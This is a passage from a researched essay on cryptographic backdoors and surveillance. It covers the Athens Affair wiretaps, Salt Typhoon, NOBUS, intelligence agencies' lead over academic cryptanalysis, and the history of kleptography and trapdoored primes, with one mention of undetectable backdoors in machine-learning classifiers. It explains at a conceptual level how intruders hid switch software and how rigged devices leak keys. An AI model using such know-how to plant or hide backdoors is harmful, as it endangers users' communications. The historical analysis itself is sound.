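Unlike Juniper's intruder, the people who bugged the Greek government did not have to make a new key, because the equipment already contained a function for copying calls.

Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap a line when a court orders it. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain how this worked in the Ericsson switches that connected Vodafone's calls. One program in the switch copied the conversation to a second phone line. A separate management program let staff enter the court's request and kept a record of it. Auditors could then check for taps without a matching request, which would be a sign of abuse.

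Vodafone Greece had not bought the interception option. Activating it would have cost millions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). But a software upgrade in early 2003 put the copying program in the switches, so Vodafone had the part that could tap calls but not the part that recorded who had asked for a tap.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software in three of Vodafone's exchanges to operate the copying program directly. They altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the exchanges. Their software kept its own list of target numbers, sent copies of the calls to a set of mobile phones, and removed itself from the list of running programs. The intruders could turn off the activity log by adding six spaces after an administrator's command, which let them change their targets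 without leaving a record.

They tapped about 100 people, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, his wife, several ministers, military officers, activists and an employee of the US embassy. Investigators never found any recordings and do not know how many calls anyone listened to.

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. Ericsson examined regularly saved copies of the switch's memory and found the list of targets, then the hidden programs. The work took five weeks and involved reconstructing the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code.

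Vodafone removed the software on 8 March, which probably warned the intruders before the police could locate their phones. The next day Costas Tsalikidis, who headed the company's network planning, was found dead in an apparent suicide. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no established connection between his death and the wiretaps. Vodafone later wiped access logs in an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for one exchange. Greece's communications-privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

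Suspects have included insiders at Vodafone, a Greek contractor that wrote software for Ericsson, and American intelligence. Prevelakis and Spinellis could neither confirm nor rule out any of these theories. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a headline in the Darknet Diaries podcast's source list, though a warrant does not prove who was responsible.

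The intruders used a legal, openly documented function, not a covert backdoor, but it created a similar danger. The security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the case as evidence that built-in interception functions attract abuse, as Spinellis noted at the time.

### Salt Typhoon

A larger intrusion came to light in the United States in 2024. Hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. FBI and CISA officials said that the FBI had identified the activity and that the two agencies had then notified the companies. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

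In November 2024, FBI and CISA officials said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The officials said the hackers had also copied some of the data that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

That information could be very valuable to a foreign service because it might reveal which of its agents the FBI was watching. But the official finding is narrower than the common claim that China took over America's wiretapping system, since hackers can copy information held for law enforcement without operating the taps. According to Fortune (2024), officials also thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, not just surveillance records.

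The Salt Typhoon hackers got in through flaws in equipment from Fortinet and Cisco, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They do not seem to have used the interception function to get in either, so the case is weaker evidence than the Greek one that such functions are dangerous. But it shows that intruders who got into a carrier by other means could reach material collected for the police.

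In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment in American data centres, years after regulators had restricted them. SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns* adds that China Mobile's network appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. The committee did not allege that the carriers' employees took part.

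In November, a lawsuit led to the release of a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. It warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, including SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange information about calls. Former officials said the Salt Typhoon hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get into the networks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the attack, but that may overstate the report's importance if the hackers got in another way.

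Hackers also breached the FBI's own surveillance records. On 17 February 2026, the FBI detected unusual activity on a system holding data from court-authorised tools that record whom a suspect calls but not the conversation. It later classified the breach as a "major incident" (Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*). Several news organisations reported that officials suspected China. When the breach first became public, it was unclear whether it was connected to Salt Typhoon (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*).

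### When "nobody but us" held

NOBUS held best when outsiders needed a secret number to use the backdoor and could only study the product or listen to its traffic. The NSA's P and Q were public for years, and nobody is known to have calculated the number linking them. Anyone who found it would have had good reason to keep quiet, but the mathematics is so hard that a secret discovery is unlikely. The xz Utils backdoor was safe from outsiders for a similar reason.

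NOBUS failed where the backdoor didn't depend on a secret number. To read the messages, the BND's partners needed only Crypto AG's algorithms and some skill. In Greece, the intruders needed expert knowledge of Ericsson's switches and a way to get into them. Those are serious obstacles for a criminal, but much smaller ones for a foreign intelligence agency.

NOBUS failed at Juniper without anyone breaking the mathematics. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q, which made the secret number behind it useless, so there was no need to find that number. A secret key protects a backdoor from people who can only read the product's code, but not from people who can change it. The SolarWinds operation suggests that a state can realistically get this kind of access.

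Someone able to change a company's source code could also add a backdoor from scratch, as Juniper's intruder did with the password. The password was a worse backdoor than the altered Dual_EC_DRBG because using it left a small record that the intruder would have to delete, and anyone who found it in the software could log in too. Because ScreenOS already contained Dual_EC_DRBG, the intruder could make ScreenOS leak its encryption keys by replacing only Q and the test answer. Without Dual_EC_DRBG, this would probably have required much larger changes, which a programmer would have been more likely to notice.

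Juniper had chosen its own Q, and there is no public evidence that the NSA knew the secret number needed to exploit it, so we can't conclude that China captured a working American backdoor. But if Bloomberg's account is right, the Pentagon pressed Juniper to adopt a generator that could hold a backdoor while its own departments were buying the firewalls. The intruder could then have read those departments' VPN traffic too.

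## How far ahead of published research have intelligence agencies been?

In the cases that have become public, secret cryptographic research was roughly two to sixteen years ahead of published work. Both the NSA and IBM, a private company, had the longest lead. In the most recent case, the Flame spyware discovered in 2012, nobody has been able to show that the attackers had any lead, and their method was less efficient than one already published.

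The size of the lead matters because an agency far ahead of the universities gets little uplift from their papers.

### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

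James Ellis of GCHQ showed in a classified paper of January 1970 that two people could, in principle, communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* traces the idea to an earlier scheme for telephone calls, in which the person receiving the call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, and the caller doesn't need a key. Ellis's version needed huge tables of numbers and was impractical.

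His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. It was essentially the method now called RSA. In a small example, the recipient picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, you compute 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the exponent 7. An eavesdropper can factor 33 to find them, but nobody knows a practical way to do this when each prime is hundreds of digits long.

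In 1974 a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published nearly the same method in 1976, along with the general idea of public-key encryption. They did not know about the British work, according to an official American profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977.

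GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until 1997, when it began publishing six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Diffie accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel (Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*). GCHQ later released two of James Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech by its director (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

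In March 1994, the NSA's internal magazine, Cryptolog, credited Cocks and Ellis and called their priority a "poorly kept secret" that was still classified. GCHQ therefore did not make up the story when it went public in 1997. But the magazine doesn't confirm the exact years, and an agency that dates its own discoveries has an obvious reason to date them early.

### How DES resisted a secret attack

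The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, began when a bank asked IBM to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The US government adopted IBM's design as a national standard in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the message block with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. IBM published the tables but did not explain how it chose them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

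*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally explained the design of the S-boxes. Coppersmith, who had helped design them, wrote that the team had chosen them to resist an attack that no outsider knew about at the time. IBM called it the T attack, and it is now called differential cryptanalysis.

The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in particular bits, and tracks the difference through the cipher. DES adds the key by flipping a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. Both messages in a pair get the same flips, so the difference entering an S-box in the first round does not depend on the key. The key does affect the difference that comes out, but some output differences are much more common than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, eight of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output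 difference. An attacker who guesses that output difference is right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if every result were equally likely. By chaining such guesses from round to round, the attacker can predict the difference in the final output. When a pair shows the predicted difference, the earlier guesses were probably right too, which reveals some of the key.

IBM's designers limited the odds of each bet. In every S-box, no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference could produce the same output difference, so each S-box that the difference passes through cuts the chance of success to a quarter or less. They also made differences spread. If two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the wiring sends the four output bits of each S-box to six S-boxes in the next round. (Neighbouring S-boxes share some bits.)

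Coppersmith argues that the difference must therefore pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The best published version of the attack has to predict 12 rounds, or about 19 S-boxes. If the predictions are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is at most one in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who publicly developed differential cryptanalysis, estimated that using it to break DES would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages. A machine encrypting a million of them a second would need about five years, and it would have to be the target's own machine, because only that machine has the key. Fewer rounds make the attack much easier. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reported that an eight-round version could be broken in a few minutes on a personal computer.

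Outsiders gradually caught up on differential cryptanalysis. The Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. IBM had known the method since 1974, so its lead was about 16 years. According to a note in Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before the book went to press.

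It is less clear when the NSA learned of the attack. Coppersmith writes that IBM kept its design reasons secret after talks with the agency, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and deprived the United States of an advantage. The NSA therefore knew about the attack by the time of those talks, but Coppersmith does not say whether it knew beforehand or heard about it from IBM.

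Coppersmith acknowledged that he was defending his own work, but the S-boxes are public, so anyone can check his main claim by counting the pairs.

The NSA did openly weaken DES in another way, by pushing for a shorter key. Schneier and colleagues report that IBM first planned a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56, which left 1/256 as many keys to try as IBM's plan. The final cipher resisted mathematical attacks but was more vulnerable to anyone with enough computers to try every key, which would have suited an agency that expected to have more computers than its rivals. It looks like NOBUS by scarcity, though the outcome of a compromise is poor evidence of what the NSA intended.

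### The unexplained change to SHA

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits. Digital signatures usually cover only that string, so two messages with the same hash, called a collision, can share a signature. Finding a collision in a 160-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. This is far fewer than 2¹⁶⁰ for the same reason that a group of 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday.

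NIST published a 160-bit hash function called SHA in 1993. Two years later it added one operation, a bit rotation, to the way the function prepares its input. NIST said this corrected a technical weakness but did not describe it. According to later reports, the NSA had found a way to produce collisions faster than trial and error. Cryptographers now call the original version SHA-0 and the revised one SHA-1.

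In 1997 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found an attack on SHA-0 that needed about 2⁵⁸ attempts, roughly four million times fewer than trial and error. In 1998 the French cryptographers Chabaud and Joux published an attack that used the same pattern of differences, which they had found independently. Their method was no faster than trial and error against SHA-1, so the 1995 change appears to have been a genuine repair.

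If the NSA had known about the weakness in 1993, it would presumably have fixed the standard before it was published. The agency's lead was therefore probably two to five years. The fix may have shortened that lead, because anyone who compared the two versions could see which operation to study.

### Flame

Flame infected computers mainly in the Middle East, especially in Iran. It collected documents, keystrokes, Skype conversations and sound from the microphone. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed it together.

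Flame could spread across a local network by posing as Windows Update. Windows installs an update only if it has a valid Microsoft signature, and the attackers got one by exploiting MD5, an older hash function. Microsoft was replacing MD5 but had overlooked a licensing service that still used it to sign certificates, which are files used to confirm who owns a cryptographic key. The attackers made two certificates with the same MD5 hash, had the service sign the harmless one, and copied the signature to the other. The second certificate let them sign software that appeared to come from Microsoft.

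Wang and colleagues presented the first MD5 collisions in 2004. The two colliding files had to be identical except for some random-looking data, which made it hard to give them usefully different contents. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed that limit with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with two files with different contents and adds a short stretch of data to each so that their hashes match. Stevens and other researchers used a refined version in 2008 to create a fake certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures web browsers trust. They released their program in June 2009, about eight months before Flame's certificate became valid on 19 February 2010.

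Researchers generally expected Flame's makers to have used the public program. Only one of the two certificates was available, but Stevens could reconstruct the colliding part of the other. Only a small number of differences between two files lead to a practical attack, so his software applied each one to the surviving file and checked for a collision. It found four blocks of colliding data in 0.03 seconds. In *Counter-cryptanalysis*, Stevens reports that these blocks matched no published version of the attack. In a 2012 statement released by CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, he said that the design of this variant had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

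Later analysis made the attackers seem less impressive. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens worked out how the four blocks fitted together. Their best estimate was that each collision took 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 computations, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. The method published in 2009 needed about 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵, roughly 27 times fewer. Even the most efficient form of Flame's method would have needed about four times as much computation as the published one, although it might have run better on graphics processors.

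The details of the attack were also clumsy. To produce a collision, many bits inside the calculation must take particular values, and each of these conditions makes the search harder. Flame's first block had 328 conditions in the early steps. The public program typically took about 15 seconds to find an alternative with around 276 conditions. Fillinger and Stevens concluded that the attackers had real expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques, and that they cared more about getting a working attack than an elegant one.

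The attackers did have a lot of computing power. They probably needed many attempts, because they had to predict details of each certificate before the server issued it. In *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, Sotirov (2012) thought the forgery was 10 to 100 times harder than the 2008 demonstration, and asked whether the attackers had a much faster algorithm or a larger cluster. The later reconstruction suggests they had the larger cluster. One three-day attempt would have needed about 560 processor cores, which a university could also assemble.

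The attackers' computing power was probably limited. A trial-and-error search for a suitable collision would have taken about 2⁶⁴·⁸⁵ computations, or roughly 27 million cores running for three days. An anonymous reviewer of Fillinger and Stevens's paper pointed out that if the attackers could have run this search in a reasonable time, they would not have needed to develop a new variant.

Flame's makers built a chosen-prefix attack without the public program, but they may have needed the public ideas to do it. All four blocks use the same message differences that Wang's team had published, which suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it. Cryptographers can find the same pattern independently, as Wang and the two French cryptographers did for SHA-0.

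Stevens guesses that work on the attack began after the 2007 paper and before the June 2009 release. In that case the attackers probably took the main idea from published research and did the engineering themselves. But a security company had recorded one of Flame's files in 2007, so its makers may already have been working on it when the paper appeared. Nobody knows whether they had a collision attack by then.

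Flame's makers may also have had better methods that they chose not to use. Network Computing quoted the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who said he would expect agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique in malware. Fillinger and Stevens see little reason for such caution here, because it was not publicly known in 2010 that anyone could reconstruct an attack from one file, and attackers worried about revealing their knowledge could have used the public program. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Flame's makers had access to their government's best codebreakers, and a separate team under time pressure might not have.

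### The NSA at an academic conference

The same issue of Cryptolog that credited Cocks and Ellis has an eight-page review of Eurocrypt '92, a cryptography conference held in Hungary in May 1992. The reviewer was pleased to find "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us" and thought academics were working on problems remarkably far from the NSA's.

In one passage, the reviewer describes differential cryptanalysis as a technique "introduced outside" by Shamir. The NSA blacked out the words that follow, but the phrase implies that people inside the agency knew the technique first.

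Other passages show the NSA learning from academics, or at least being saved some work by them. The reviewer found one talk on factoring large numbers a useful update. After another talk, on speeding up a common calculation, the reviewer wrote that NSA cryptologists should perhaps be happy that others were doing such tasks for them. The reviewer also admitted not knowing enough computer science to judge a new Canadian encryption chip. These reports were apparently a regular feature, since the contents page of the magazine's first issue of 1992, held by the National Security Archive, lists a review of technical literature and a conference report.

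The reviewer's lack of interest is weak evidence that the NSA had nothing to learn from the talks. One talk described a new attack on FEAL by Mitsuru Matsui and a colleague at Mitsubishi. The reviewer summarised it and remarked that attacking FEAL had become popular. Matsui later developed the method into linear cryptanalysis and used it against DES. According to an encyclopedia article, *Data encryption standard*, it was still the best mathematical attack on DES as of 2008. The NSA may already have known the method, or the reviewer may have missed the most important result of the week.

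The reviewer was most interested in a panel on whether someone could hide a trapdoor in the numbers that a public standard relies on. NIST's proposed standard for digital signatures had prompted the discussion. Lenstra had shown that some choices of numbers would make the standard unexpectedly weak, and he told the audience that a clever programmer could sabotage a secure system with little risk of detection. Another panellist, Andrew Odlyzko, called trapdoors a "minor distraction" compared with the need for longer keys.

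Academics were therefore discussing sabotaged standards in front of an NSA employee about a decade before Dual_EC_DRBG. The review records what they said but gives no sign that any of it was new to the agency.

### Whether the lead is shrinking

The table measures each lead from the earliest known secret discovery to open publication.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
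| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, GCHQ | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA encryption | 1973, GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing a key over an open line | 1974, GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM (the NSA's date is unclear) | 1990 | About 16 years |
| The weakness in SHA-0 | 1993 to 1995, reportedly the NSA | 1997 to 1998 | 2 to 5 years |
| Chosen-prefix collisions in MD5 | By February 2010, Flame's makers | 2007 | None shown |

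The two most recent leads are shorter than the 16-year lead on differential cryptanalysis. Dual_EC_DRBG fits this trend, because Brown and Vanstone found its possible backdoor about six months after Johnson presented the generator at NIST's workshop.

The growth of academic cryptography is a good reason to expect shorter leads. When Ellis wrote his first paper, hardly anyone outside government studied the subject. By 1992 the preliminary list for Eurocrypt had 240 people from 29 countries, and researchers were regularly duplicating each other's work. One French speaker admitted that his attack on a new hash function was essentially the same as one a Belgian team had presented a few months earlier. If academics duplicate each other's work that often, they will sometimes duplicate an agency's too.

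But the trend in the table may be partly an illusion, because the public learns of a lead only after outsiders make the same discovery and someone reveals that an agency made it first. GCHQ took 27 years to acknowledge Ellis's work. With a similar delay, the public would learn in 2027 of a discovery an agency made in 2000. Long leads also take longer to become known than short ones. If an agency discovered something in 2015 and was 16 years ahead, nobody outside will discover it until 2031. The known recent cases would therefore tend to involve short leads even if agencies were as far ahead as ever.

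The early cases have a similar problem. We know about them because outsiders eventually found the same things and an agency or one of its partners chose to disclose the earlier work. If an agency made a discovery in the 1970s that no outsider has repeated, the discovery is missing from the table, even though the agency's lead is now about 50 years.

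## What did publishing, or withholding, research on backdoors change?

Published research gave defenders ways to prevent several kinds of backdoor, but they often failed to use those methods. Attempts to withhold academic work kept very little of it from being published. The release that most clearly helped attackers was a leak of finished hacking tools from the NSA.

The argument over publishing began in the 1970s, when few people outside government were studying backdoors. It was about academic cryptography as a whole.

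### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published much of the new work on encryption and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export rules, which covered encryption devices and "technical data" about them. Kahn (1979) notes in *Cryptology Goes Public* that describing such data to a foreigner at a symposium counted as export. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

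Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had published the idea of public-key encryption with Diffie the year before, was due to appear at a symposium at Cornell with two students. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman, the lawyer added that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood on the stage with him. MIT temporarily stopped sending out a report on public-key encryption. The government took no action.

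Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in their *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that Meyer had acted on his own and that the government had not harassed researchers. They also thought the vagueness of the rules was discouraging research. The NSA's declassified Cold War history also says that Meyer "took matters into his own hands", but it adds that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". Using the export rules was one idea under discussion.

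### The secrecy orders

The government had firmer legal power over inventors, because it could order them to keep an invention secret when they applied for a patent. According to a U.S. Congress report, 6,149 such orders were in force at the end of 1958, and the number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next 20 years.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later he received a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained the device to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason and no end date (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order for a voice scrambler they hoped to sell for about $100. After protests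 and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director within days of Meyer's letter, argued that Davida had no claim to academic freedom because he had sought a patent. Inman said there would have been no order if Davida had published in a journal instead. His legal point was fair, but it meant that the government could silence professors who applied for patents but not those who only published.

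The NSA was divided over the scrambler, according to a declassified NSA article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). By that account, the agency's research and communications-security staff opposed the order because the scrambler used well-known techniques. The operations staff wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

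### Inman's argument

A board of senior NSA officials gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. G Group, a codebreaking division whose targets included developing countries, wanted to do nothing because it feared that any public debate would prompt those countries to buy better cipher machines.

Inman first had his lawyers draft a bill to create a board that could suppress sensitive work for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade, and the bill never passed. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director and said that the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests".

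He could not give examples in public. In 1981, a lecturer in an internal NSA course explained the reasoning more fully. If first-class American mathematicians published on codebreaking, the lecturer said, they would probably educate the countries the NSA was spying on, which would then improve their encryption. The lecturer thought academics might also publish an attack on America's own ciphers, but considered this less likely. On the related question of how much to reveal about American equipment, the lecturer warned against thinking only of the Soviet Union, because some information would teach Moscow little but be extremely valuable to less advanced countries.

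This is a strong argument that secrecy can be worthwhile even when the main adversary already knows the secret. Cipher equipment also stays in use for a long time. In 1982 some American machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, so one paper could shorten the useful life of a great deal of equipment. The exchange was also one-sided, as the lecturer had yet to see any unclassified Soviet document on cryptography.

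Crypto AG is a concrete example that supports the argument, but Inman could not have mentioned it. In 1979 the CIA and the BND were selling weak machines through the company to governments that mostly had no advanced cryptographers. Those customers could have learned what to look for from the correlation attack Siegenthaler published in the mid-1980s, but none is known to have left because of it.

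Kahn doubted that governments reacted as quickly as the NSA feared. In 1941 Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. In 1960 two NSA defectors named countries whose codes the agency was reading, and several of those countries kept the same codes. Kahn thought cheap electronics were already making codebreaking considerably harder by putting excellent cipher machines within reach of more countries.

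Hellman objected mainly that Inman counted only one kind of loss. Businesses were starting to store and send their records by computer, and without good public encryption anyone could steal them. Davida objected that nobody could tell in advance which mathematics to restrict. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, was not about codes, yet he considered it trivial to turn one of its theorems into an encryption method.

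The record of research grants supports Davida's position. The NSA reviewed and approved the government grant that Ron Rivest used to develop RSA. The agency's historians complained that his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, formed a group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge the need for it.

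The group proposed that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply. Everyone in the group accepted the plan except Davida, who thought it might lead to compulsory controls.

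By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and both times it reached an agreement with the authors. Neither Wallerstein nor the NSA's history mentions a paper that went unpublished because of the review. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might be published anyway, since a journal would have the paper at the same time as the NSA.

The arrangement lasted only about a decade, even though conditions were unusually favourable. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency understood the subject well enough to judge the papers. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the arrangement "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied.

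Inman also said that the damage had been smaller than he had feared, because foreign users adopted strong encryption more slowly than the NSA had expected. This partly supports Kahn's scepticism. When asked whether he would make the same decisions again, Inman said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. *Non-Secret Encryption*, which Bomgardner wrote for the NSA's history centre, notes that the Cryptologic Hall of Honor inducted Diffie in 2020.

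Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the NSA turned to research funding and national standards, where it had much more control than over publication. In 1980 Inman warned the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of work proposed by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both men anyway, but Adleman had to let it review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before he published them. Standards were a better way to influence what people used, as Dual_EC_DRBG later showed.

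### Kleptography

By the 1990s academics were studying backdoors directly. In 1996 and 1997 Adam Young and Moti Yung published papers on what they called kleptography. They showed how a manufacturer could build an encryption device that leaks its users' secret keys through its normal output, in a form only the manufacturer can read.

One of their designs was for RSA, whose public keys include the product of two secret primes. The rigged device encrypts the first prime with the manufacturer's public key, then looks for a second prime that makes the product begin with the encrypted result. Suppose the first prime is 53 and encrypting it gives 73. The device could choose 139 as the second prime, because 53 × 139 = 7,367. The manufacturer reads 7,367 from the user's public key, decrypts 73 to get 53, and divides 7,367 by 53 to get 139. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, the leading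 digits look random to everyone else.

An engineer who took the device apart would find the backdoor but could not use it, because that requires a secret key and the device contains only the manufacturer's public key. This makes the design NOBUS ("nobody but us"). Schneier and colleagues consider it a danger mainly in closed hardware, since anyone able to read the code would find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues later proved a similar result for AI classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

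Young and Yung built on work by Gustavus Simmons, who had studied ways to verify a US-Soviet nuclear treaty. The NSA wanted to use a Soviet-designed cipher to prove compliance. Simmons and others warned that a rigged cipher could also leak secrets, such as which missile silos were in use. In one cipher he examined, every message had two valid encrypted forms. The intended recipient of the leak could tell them apart, so choosing between them could send one hidden bit.

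No public document shows whether the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had read Young and Yung. The only evidence that kleptography inspired the generator is the order of the dates. The banking committee started the project that produced it around 1998, a year after the second group of papers. But the NSA already knew about leaking ciphers from the treaty work, and its reviewer had listened to a panel on sabotaged standards in 1992.

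The papers did not help NIST much either. Seven years after they appeared, Kelsey still did not see why it mattered that Q had a matching private key.

### What defenders gained

The Clipper Chip, which the US government openly announced as a way to access encrypted calls, used a classified cipher. Each device sent a block of data that let the government recover the key for that call, using other keys that two agencies held in escrow. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if this block passed a test.

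In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that Clipper devices used a checksum of only 16 bits to test the block of data from which the government could recover a user's key. A user could feed random blocks to his own device until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average, or some 42 minutes on the prototype Blaze tested. Another Clipper device would then decrypt the user's messages normally, but the government could not recover the key from the false block. Blaze did not need to know the secret cipher.

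This flaw helped users avoid surveillance but did not let outsiders listen in. The government abandoned Clipper within a few years, but the scheme also had few buyers and many opponents, so it is unclear how much Blaze's paper contributed.

In 2014, the year after the Snowden leaks, Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway studied what happens when someone replaces a user's encryption program with a rigged copy. Many programs add a random value to each message, so the same message has many valid encrypted forms. A rigged copy can try random values until the encrypted message also encodes part of the key. The defence is to use a program that keeps a count of its messages and allows only one valid encrypted form for each. A rigged copy of such a program cannot leak anything without producing different output from the original. This works only if the published algorithm has no backdoor,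 so it would not have helped against Dual_EC_DRBG.

Schneier and colleagues' ten-part scoring scheme is more useful for understanding what a saboteur might prefer than for finding a backdoor. One property it scores is whether the saboteur can detect other people exploiting the weakness. A saboteur with that ability might risk planting a weakness that anyone could use, then report it anonymously to the vendor once rivals start using it.

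### Trapdoored primes

Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, revisited how hard it is to hide a trapdoor in a prime number. Most speakers on the 1992 panel had thought it would be difficult. Several common methods for signing messages and agreeing on keys use a large public prime. They are secure because it is hard to work out which power someone raised a number to if you see only the remainder after dividing by that prime. This is another form of the discrete logarithm problem.

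To create a trapdoor, someone chooses a simple formula and calculates the prime from it. For example, x³ + 3x + 1 with x = 10 gives the prime 1,031, whose digits (1, 0, 3, 1) are the formula's coefficients. A fraction hides the formula better. Using x = 8/5 and multiplying the result by 5³ gives 8³ + 3 × 8 × 5² + 5³ = 1,237, which is also prime but has no obvious pattern. Anyone who knows the formula can use a much faster version of the usual attack.

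The researchers made a 1,024-bit prime of this kind and solved a discrete logarithm with it in a little over two months on a university computer cluster. According to estimates they cite, attacking an ordinary prime of that size would take special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They found no trapdoored primes in wide use, but the trapdoor is so hard to detect that this is only weak evidence that none are being used.

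The remedy is to generate the prime from a published starting value, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The American signature standard already described how to do this but made publishing the value optional, and hardly anyone published it. In 2015, 37 percent of the million most popular websites supported the same 1,024-bit prime, which came with the Apache web server and had no published starting value.

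The paper probably helped intelligence agencies little, because Daniel Gordon had already published methods for hiding such trapdoors in 1992. Defenders learned that the attack had become practical, and that they needed to replace or verify primes they had been using without checking.

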